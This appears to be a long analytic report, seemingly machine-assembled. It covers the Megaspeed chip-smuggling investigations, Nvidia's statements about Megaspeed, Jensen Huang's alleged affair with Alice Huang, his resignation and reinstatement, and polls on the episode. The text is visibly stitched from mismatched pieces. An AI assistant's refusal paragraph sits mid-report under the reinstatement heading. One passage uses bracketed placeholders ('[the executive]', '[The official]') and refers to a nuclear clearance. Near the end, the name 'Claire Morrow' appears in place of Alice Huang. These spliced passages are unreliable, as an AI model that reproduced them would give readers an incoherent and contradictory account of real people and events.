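The company could also leave the servers where they are and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. The customer could train an AI model in Malaysia without any chips entering China. Such rentals have often been legal, because the export rules were written mainly to control where hardware goes. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, nevertheless listed remote access alongside smuggling in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The two may not differ much for national security, since both give China computing power it lacks. But counting the servers would detect only the smuggling.

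### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware after the start of 2023, including more than 136,000 graphics processing units (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). That hardware would be enough to train a leading AI model. The company had no revenue in 2023.

The AI boom produced other examples of such suspicious-looking growth. CoreWeave, an American company in the same business, increased its revenue from about $16 million in 2022 to about $1.9 billion in 2024. Megaspeed's origins are more unusual, because it began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. US investigators are examining who owns it now. If its ultimate parent were in China, sales of advanced chips to Megaspeed would have needed a license even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

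According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Stanciuc summarizes, Nvidia gave US officials a figure for the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low, a gap equal to more than a third of Megaspeed's reported total. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inspections had found everything where it should be. The next month, it said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but did not say how many chips were there. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-center operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

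This evidence makes Nvidia's assurances less credible, including its directors' assurance about national security. It doesn't prove that any chips went to China, because hardware in an unexpected warehouse may be waiting for a data center that is still being built.

Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. A spokesman said the ban covers all sales and shipments and is still in force, except for parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department later allowed. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 for about $787 million. That is about $45,000 per chip, a high price for a spare part. The GB300 was also a new model that year, so the chips could hardly have been replacing old stock.

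Tangermann writes that lawmakers are asking why Nvidia continued to sell to Megaspeed after the ban. The trade records show who received the chips, but not that Nvidia knowingly supplied them. A server maker could have delivered an order accepted before June, or a reseller could have ignored the ban. Either way, the imports suggest that the ban did not work. They may still have been legal, because a company's no-sale list is not law and the US government had not yet blacklisted Megaspeed.

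Nvidia's explanations of the ban are also hard to reconcile. In November 2025, the company told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. If Nvidia had already cut Megaspeed off five months earlier, it left out the most important fact. In about August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had ended the business because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, and that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. On November 10, 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

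### The Commerce, Justice and Singapore investigations

The clearest official account of the case is the Department of Justice's (2026) joint statement with Commerce, published on November 17. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement identifies as its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

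The departments did not announce what the inspectors had found or accuse anyone of diverting a particular shipment. They promised to act against Megaspeed for any crime that "may have occurred". As of early December, prosecutors had announced no charges in the case.

Singapore has also been investigating. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to officials whom the Washington Post quoted and Public Trust Tracker cites. This seems a strange way to treat an ally that had detained the main suspect, although prosecutors sometimes share little evidence while they build their own case. Alice Huang is now in China, where neither country can easily question her.

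On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to buy controlled American technology. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) covered the decision the same day. Commerce cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Officials can meet that standard without showing that any diversion has happened, so the listing confirms that the government is suspicious but not that it has proof.

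Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the rule blacklisting Megaspeed lacked a footnote that often extends such bans to chips made abroad, as most of Nvidia's are. The Commerce Department replied that existing rules cover those chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The listing took more than a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce, which he said "had the pen". Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. If that caution caused the delay, Megaspeed benefited from American diplomacy and did not need help from anyone at Nvidia.

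Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illegal exports to China, and it has since hired a US law firm to take a census of its chips. A good census could largely settle whether chips were physically smuggled. If the lawyers match the serial numbers of 136,000 processors to the sales records, and an independent inspector confirms the result, few chips can be in China. If 20,000 are missing, Megaspeed will have to explain where they went. But Megaspeed is paying for the census, which could not show who had been using the chips over the internet.

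### What Jensen Huang conceded to Congress

In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 1, the House committees repeatedly asked him whether he stood by this. According to the majority, he refused to answer directly, pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures and called smuggling a "complex problem", but no longer denied it happened.

Two days later he went further. When Scott asked whether he believed that "Megaspeed or someone else" was smuggling, he answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026) reported the concession. Because the question also covered other possible smugglers, his answer did not concede anything about Megaspeed in particular.

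The concession was not very surprising, since federal prosecutors under Trump had already charged 17 people in six separate investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to the joint statement. What Nvidia knew is harder to establish. Huang planned to testify that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

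Nvidia's correspondence with the government could test that defense. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding the letters in which Commerce may have warned the company. If officials told Nvidia in 2024 that they suspected Megaspeed, its claim of ignorance would be harder to believe. Jensen Huang could not tell the House committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the buyer or why it had stopped the sales. He referred many such questions to Teter.

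Many senators had already reached a conclusion about the harm. Scott opened the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized", and in the same statement said the committee was beginning a "quest for facts". Warren told the audience that the main questions were not about whom Jensen Huang had slept with. She accused him of lying to protect his profits, and said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-center project in Shanghai. Investigators could check the claim about the chips, but no agency has publicly confirmed it.

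Whether diverted chips make the United States less secure depends partly on whether one accepts the reasoning behind the export controls. Jensen Huang told the House committees that it would be good for America to sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. He has long argued that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On that view, smuggling is illegal but may not do much strategic damage. The government's position is mixed, since it lets Nvidia sell H200s to China while prosecuting people for smuggling other chips. But GB300s are considerably more powerful than H200s, and tens of thousands of them would help a Chinese laboratory that could not buy them legally. If such a shipment did reach China, it would be hard to deny that the export controls had seriously failed.

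### Whether the affair had any part in the diversion

Even if Megaspeed did send chips to China, the affair would have compromised US national security through this channel only if it helped Megaspeed get the chips or hide what it did with them. The dates are consistent with that, but they aren't strong evidence for it.

| Date | Megaspeed | Jensen Huang and Alice Huang |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Its owners rename 7Road International as Megaspeed | Have not yet met, by his account |
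| Late 2023 | Still has no revenue | Meet, by his account |
| 2024 | Assets reach almost $3 billion; Commerce opens its investigation | Begin a sexual relationship, by his account |
| June 2025 | Nvidia bars sales; agents inspect the premises | Relationship continues |
| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves, by the company's account | Relationship continues |
| November 2025 | Imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips, according to trade records | Relationship continues through the year |

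The most suspicious period is 2024, when Megaspeed grew enormously just as the relationship began. Nvidia could not make enough chips that year to meet demand, so a word from its chief executive could have moved a small customer up the queue. He told the House committees that he had thought Megaspeed had "good operations", which suggests he had at least formed an opinion of it.

But Megaspeed's line of business and its timing could explain its success without the affair, and the people charged in the six other smuggling investigations apparently had no such relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia also barred Megaspeed in the middle of the relationship, which is evidence against the theory that Jensen Huang was protecting it. The later imports add little support for that theory because Alice Huang had already left Megaspeed, if its account is accurate.

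She could also have used the relationship without his help. Server makers may return an executive's calls, and lenders may trust her plans, because she is known to be close to Jensen Huang, even if he never speaks on her behalf. Teter's remark that she exaggerated her importance fits this explanation slightly better than it fits a conspiracy, though a lawyer trying to distance Nvidia from her would also say that.

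Nvidia's records from 2024 could probably settle much of this. They should show who approved the sales to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed waited as long as similar customers, and whether anyone waived the usual checks. If Megaspeed got its chips on ordinary terms, the smuggling case and the alleged affair are probably unrelated, even though both involve the same person.

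## Jensen Huang's reinstatement and the polls that followed

I can't write this paragraph as fact because I know of no record of Jensen Huang having an affair, resigning from Nvidia or being reinstated, or of a poll about it. These events may postdate my training data. If you share the poll and reliable reporting on the events, I can write the paragraph from those sources. If this is for a fictional scenario, I can write it with an invented executive and company.

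### From refusal to reinstatement

The Trump administration split over Jensen Huang while YouGov was still polling. *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a wholesale cleaning at Nvidia on Sunday, November 15, and that Trump backed Huang's return on Monday. Polling ended that Monday, so most respondents had probably answered before they could know Trump's position.

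On Tuesday morning, Jensen Huang posted on X that he would be honored to return to Nvidia if the directors thought it best for the company and the country. *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* (Hanson, 2026) quotes the post, in which he also admitted "serious mistakes in my personal life". That evening Harvey Jones, the board's new chairman, opened Nvidia's quarterly earnings call by telling analysts that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang.

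Jones also gave a reason for the resignation, which Nvidia had not done five days earlier. He said that Jensen Huang had left voluntarily after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". This explanation did not mention a leak. Some respondents in the mid-November poll may have taken the resignation as proof that secrets had got out, and Jones spoke a day too late to correct them. He refused to say more, and none of the eight analysts who asked questions mentioned Jensen Huang by name.

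Nvidia had just reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, and its shares rose 5.2% after hours. The shares still fell sharply that week, and some investors feared that Nvidia's support for other AI companies would weaken without its founder, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The opening price on November 23 implies that the shares had closed at about $124 the previous Friday, just over half of October's record of $239.24. Employees, investors and Elon Musk signed a petition for Jensen Huang's return. Paul Graham, who founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake.

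Administration officials spent the following weekend planning Huang's return and offering assurances to Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Trump spoke to Huang on Sunday and publicly called for his return. On Monday the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director.

Trump took credit for Huang's reinstatement. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He wouldn't say whether he had called into the board's meeting, but said he was "represented" there.

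The president's main motive seems to have been economic. He has staked the country's growth on AI, according to PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026), and he wrote that the American economy needed Jensen Huang's leadership of Nvidia. Investors evidently agreed, as Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on the news and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 5%. The president could have wanted Jensen Huang back for economic reasons, whatever he believed about Alice Huang.

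In Nvidia's announcement of Jensen Huang's reinstatement, the directors said that after a series of meetings with him, they were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". They also said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no risk to national security, but they did not name the officials. They promised that the independent directors' investigation would continue until it was finished, and they set up another committee to oversee export controls and security risks. Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer.

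None of this explains very well what had changed in six days. The directors announced no findings from their investigation. They may have learned something reassuring in private, but the visible changes were a collapsing share price and pressure from the president. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, told Nolan that the board "knew it had no choice". Huamani and Madhani compare the episode to OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which its board reversed within days after employees revolted. Both boards faced pressure from supporters of the former chief executive, but OpenAI's had not needed anyone's assurance that Altman was safe to rehire.

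### What the government's assurance could settle

Trump said Attorney General Todd Blanche had told him that the government had no evidence of Jensen Huang breaking the law, Huamani and Madhani report. Trump also said the government "has no reason to believe" that Huang's return to Nvidia poses any risk to national security, according to CBS News' *Trump says "no reason to believe" Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia poses* (2026).

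The statement about unlawful conduct covers only crimes by Jensen Huang. It would not cover a lawful but indiscreet remark about Trump's thinking on chip sales. It also does not clear Alice Huang. Earlier in November, Blanche had told reporters that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about whether she was a Chinese spy, and that it was "investigating or looking at it". Blanche's reported assurance could therefore be true even if she was an agent and had passed on something valuable.

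The statement about risk concerns the future, while YouGov had asked about the past. A publicly known affair gives a blackmailer very little leverage, so [the executive] could be safer to employ now than in 2025, even if something leaked then. A person could also believe that nothing leaked and still think he had shown too little judgment to be trusted again. [The official] may be closer to that view, since he thinks [the executive] is unlikely to get another nuclear clearance.

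How much comfort to take from a lack of evidence depends on how likely investigators were to find it. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a probability *p* that the affair exposed something sensitive, and that investigators would have discovered this by now with probability *d*. If they have found nothing, the probability of exposure falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Starting from 50%, a failed search that had an 80% chance of success reduces the probability to 17%, while one that had a 20% chance reduces it only to 44%.

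Both kinds of search were under way. US officials had reportedly been watching Alice Huang for more than a year, so they had a fair chance of intercepting any message in which she passed on a secret, but much less chance of learning about a private conversation that neither person wrote down. Nvidia's investigation was only fifteen days old.

Reuters later reported that the FBI and the CIA were less alarmed by the intelligence on Alice Huang than Marco Rubio was, so the directors would have been more reassured if they had spoken to the FBI than if they had spoken to Rubio. Trump relayed the assurance to support a decision he had demanded the night before, which is a reason for caution, but the reported views of the FBI and CIA make it more credible than his word alone.

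Trump sometimes went further than the assurance. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that, moments before the announcement, he told a PBS reporter that Jensen Huang "did absolutely nothing wrong from that standpoint". Yet the same day he urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls.

For the directors, the assurance probably settled the most pressing practical matter. They could rehire Jensen Huang without expecting prosecutors to charge him the next week, and without defying the government. It could not tell them whether his affair had already done damage.

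Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that the administration's rush to reinstate Jensen Huang "underscores the need for Congress to act", and promised that Democrats would investigate any wrongdoing by the administration or by Nvidia's executives. PBS News' *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes the episode as more campaign fuel for 2028 for the Democrats, who had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. Republican committee chairmen also went ahead with their own questioning of Huang in December.

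Nolan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has also opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. The commission could find against Nvidia even if nothing reached China.

### What Americans thought of the reinstatement

YouGov polled its American panel about Huang's return on the day it happened. *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang* (2026), one of YouGov's quick daily polls, asked whether people approved or disapproved of his return "two weeks after Huang resigned". It was actually eleven days. The mistake makes the board look slightly less hasty, but is unlikely to have changed many answers.

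The question was much more incomplete than inaccurate, with no mention of the affair, Alice Huang, national security or Trump. A respondent who had missed the news would have learned only that a company had rehired its former boss, which sounds harmless. The question was therefore a fairly neutral test of opinion about the return, but a poor measure of what people thought about espionage.

The Economist/YouGov conducted the fullest survey a few days later, polling 1,633 US citizens from November 27 to 30. Americans were about twice as likely to call the reinstatement a bad idea as a good one, according to YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026). Sixty percent disapproved of Trump's involvement, and 19% approved.

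The second result is firmer evidence of a majority. If the margin of error was at most ±3.5 points, as in the comparable polls from the past year, at least 56% of citizens disapproved of what Trump had done, while the 54% could represent as little as half the country. YouGov's *Democrats in Congress become less unpopular, Nvidia reinstatement is panned, and more* (2026) correctly reports that opinion was against the reinstatement, but "about twice as likely" doesn't show how many people had an opinion or whether a majority disapproved, since it would fit a split of 60% to 30% or of 40% to 20%.

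Critics of Jensen Huang's reinstatement outnumbered its supporters by about two to one, while critics of President Trump's involvement outnumbered its supporters by more than three to one, so some respondents must have answered the two questions differently. They may have thought that Nvidia needed Huang but that a president should not choose a company's chief executive.

The order of the questions could have made respondents more critical of the reinstatement. The published list of tables has eight consecutive items on Jensen Huang and related matters, starting with how much people knew about him and Nvidia, then whether the United States should sell AI technology to China, and then whether reinstating him was a good idea. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had been thinking about China just before they judged the reinstatement. The China question could have changed which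 considerations came to mind, as in Zaller and Feldman's example of the American and Russian reporters.

The item on what people knew lets YouGov compare respondents who had followed the story with those who had not. If well-informed people were just as critical, the result probably wasn't due to guessing. The remaining items cover whether the reinstatement threatened national security, whether replacing Jensen Huang threatened the stock market, whether Democrats should investigate him, and whether companies should fire chief executives for sexual relationships with employees. Together they allow for the possibility that someone saw a security risk but accepted it for the sake of the economy.

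### Rasmussen's milder result

Rasmussen Reports appears to be the only other polling firm to have published a national survey on the scandal by early December. It questioned 1,121 likely voters by telephone and online on November 30 and December 1. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal*, 32% thought the Trump administration was justified in pushing for the reinstatement, 48% did not, and 21% were not sure. The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

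Rasmussen described voters as "divided". Neither side had a majority, but opponents led by 16 points, well outside the margin of error.

Rasmussen published a margin of error of ±3 points, smaller than YouGov's usual margin even though Rasmussen questioned about 500 fewer people. The two firms probably calculate the margin differently. For 1,121 people, the simple formula, which accounts only for chance, gives ±2.9 points, so Rasmussen seems to have made little or no allowance for weighting. If weighting reduced its precision as much as it reduces YouGov's, the true margin would be around ±4.

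Support for the president's side was 13 points higher in Rasmussen's survey than in YouGov's, a gap that chance could not easily explain. Rasmussen surveyed likely voters, who are older and more politically engaged than citizens in general, the group YouGov surveyed. Rasmussen's results have also often been more favorable to Trump than those of other firms.

The wording may also have contributed. Someone worried about their pension could call an action "justified", meaning only that there was a decent reason for it, without approving of it. But Rasmussen's description of its question mentions media reports of an affair with a woman accused of spying for China's Communist government, and that reminder should have reduced support for the administration. Differences in who answered and how the firms reached them are therefore a more likely explanation than the reminder.

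Both surveys ended too early to measure reactions to Jensen Huang's testimony. YouGov finished polling the day before the House committees questioned him behind closed doors, and Rasmussen finished on the day of that questioning, two days before his public Senate hearing.

### Worry about spies and Nvidia's reputation

YouGov had asked about espionage on November 10, two days after Jensen Huang admitted the affair and before he resigned. *How concerned, if at all, are you that foreign governments are using* (2026) asked about spies who "get information from U.S. technology companies" but didn't name China, Nvidia or Huang.

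That question measures worry rather than belief. Someone may be certain that foreign governments spy on technology companies but not be very concerned, because they assume all governments do it. Someone who thinks successful spying is rare may still worry about it a lot, because a single theft could be disastrous. The wording also implies that the spying is happening, although "if at all" makes it easy for respondents to say it doesn't bother them. Even if nearly everyone said they were very concerned, that would not show they thought this affair had done any harm.

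YouGov also looked at how the scandal had affected Nvidia's reputation. Its *Huang out* reported that the company's brand image had "taken a hit". The article must date from before Jensen Huang's return, because it calls him the former chief executive. The data probably came from BrandIndex, YouGov's daily survey about companies. Such trackers typically subtract the percentage of people with a negative view of a brand from the percentage with a positive one. If 30% are positive and 10% negative, the score is +20, and it falls to +10 if another 10% go from neutral to negative.

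A tracker can show change over time much better than a set of unrelated polls because it repeats the same questions. But Nvidia's score could fall for many reasons. Some people will have disliked the affair with an employee, and others the reports about the company's management or its dealings with Megaspeed. The score cannot separate these people from those who thought China had obtained American secrets.

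Newsweek's *Poll Of The Day* (2026) asked readers whether Trump would have supported Jensen Huang so strongly if he had been a woman. It was an open vote on a website, so only readers who found the page and cared enough to vote took part, and nobody selected or weighted them to resemble the country. However many people voted, the result would not reliably show what Americans in general think.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

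The critical answers drew 54%, 60% and then 48% in the three polls with published percentages, and someone could easily report these figures as a rise and then a fall in public anger.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Subject of the question | Critical | Favorable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov | November 13–16 | 1,628 adult citizens | Whether the affair had compromised national security | 54% | 17% | 29% |
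| The Economist/YouGov | November 27–30 | 1,633 citizens | Trump's involvement in the reinstatement | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 30–December 1 | 1,121 likely voters | Whether the administration was justified in pushing for the reinstatement | 48% | 32% | 21% |

Only the first row is about harm. The other two are about whether the president or his administration behaved properly, and a person's view of that need not depend on what they think Alice Huang learned. A shareholder might believe that secrets leaked and still be delighted to have Jensen Huang back. Someone who doesn't believe the spy story might be appalled that a president pressured a company's board.

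The later polls are weak evidence about the earlier belief, because disapproval of Trump's involvement can stay the same while that belief changes. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 54 think the affair compromised national security. If 40 of those 54 disapprove of Trump's involvement, along with 20 of the other 46, total disapproval is 60%. If the number who think security was compromised then falls by 14 points to 40, and 30 of them disapprove along with 30 of the other 60, total disapproval is still 60%.

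Nobody appears to have repeated the mid-November question. The closest substitute is the late-November question on whether the reinstatement threatened national security, but it concerns a future risk. A respondent could reasonably say that the affair had compromised security but that Huang's return did not threaten it, because the affair was now public and officials were watching. YouGov's headline and summary for that poll focused on the reinstatement and Trump's role.

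The two polls allow a better comparison of Jensen Huang's popularity. YouGov measured his favorability in both, two weeks apart, with the same method and target population. A change of more than about 4.5 points would probably be real. The comparison would show whether people liked him more or less after his return, but not what they believed about the affair.

Repeating the original question in late November would have been especially informative, because people had by then heard important news pointing in both directions. A national newspaper had reported more than a year of contact between Claire Morrow and a foreign intelligence officer. The president had announced that there was no security risk, but a news agency had revealed doubts within the intelligence services. A fall from 54% would have suggested that the assurances had persuaded some people, while a rise would have suggested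 that they had not, or that the newspaper's report had mattered more.

Even a repeat of the poll would be harder to interpret now, because Trump's declaration that Jensen Huang posed no risk and Schumer's promise to investigate gave partisans an obvious way to answer in support of their side, which they lacked in mid-November. A Republican might now say "no" out of loyalty to the president, and a Democrat "yes" out of opposition to him, without either having changed their mind about what happened. The split would not be neat, since several Republicans in Congress remained among Huang's harshest critics, but a pollster who asks the question again should publish the results by party.
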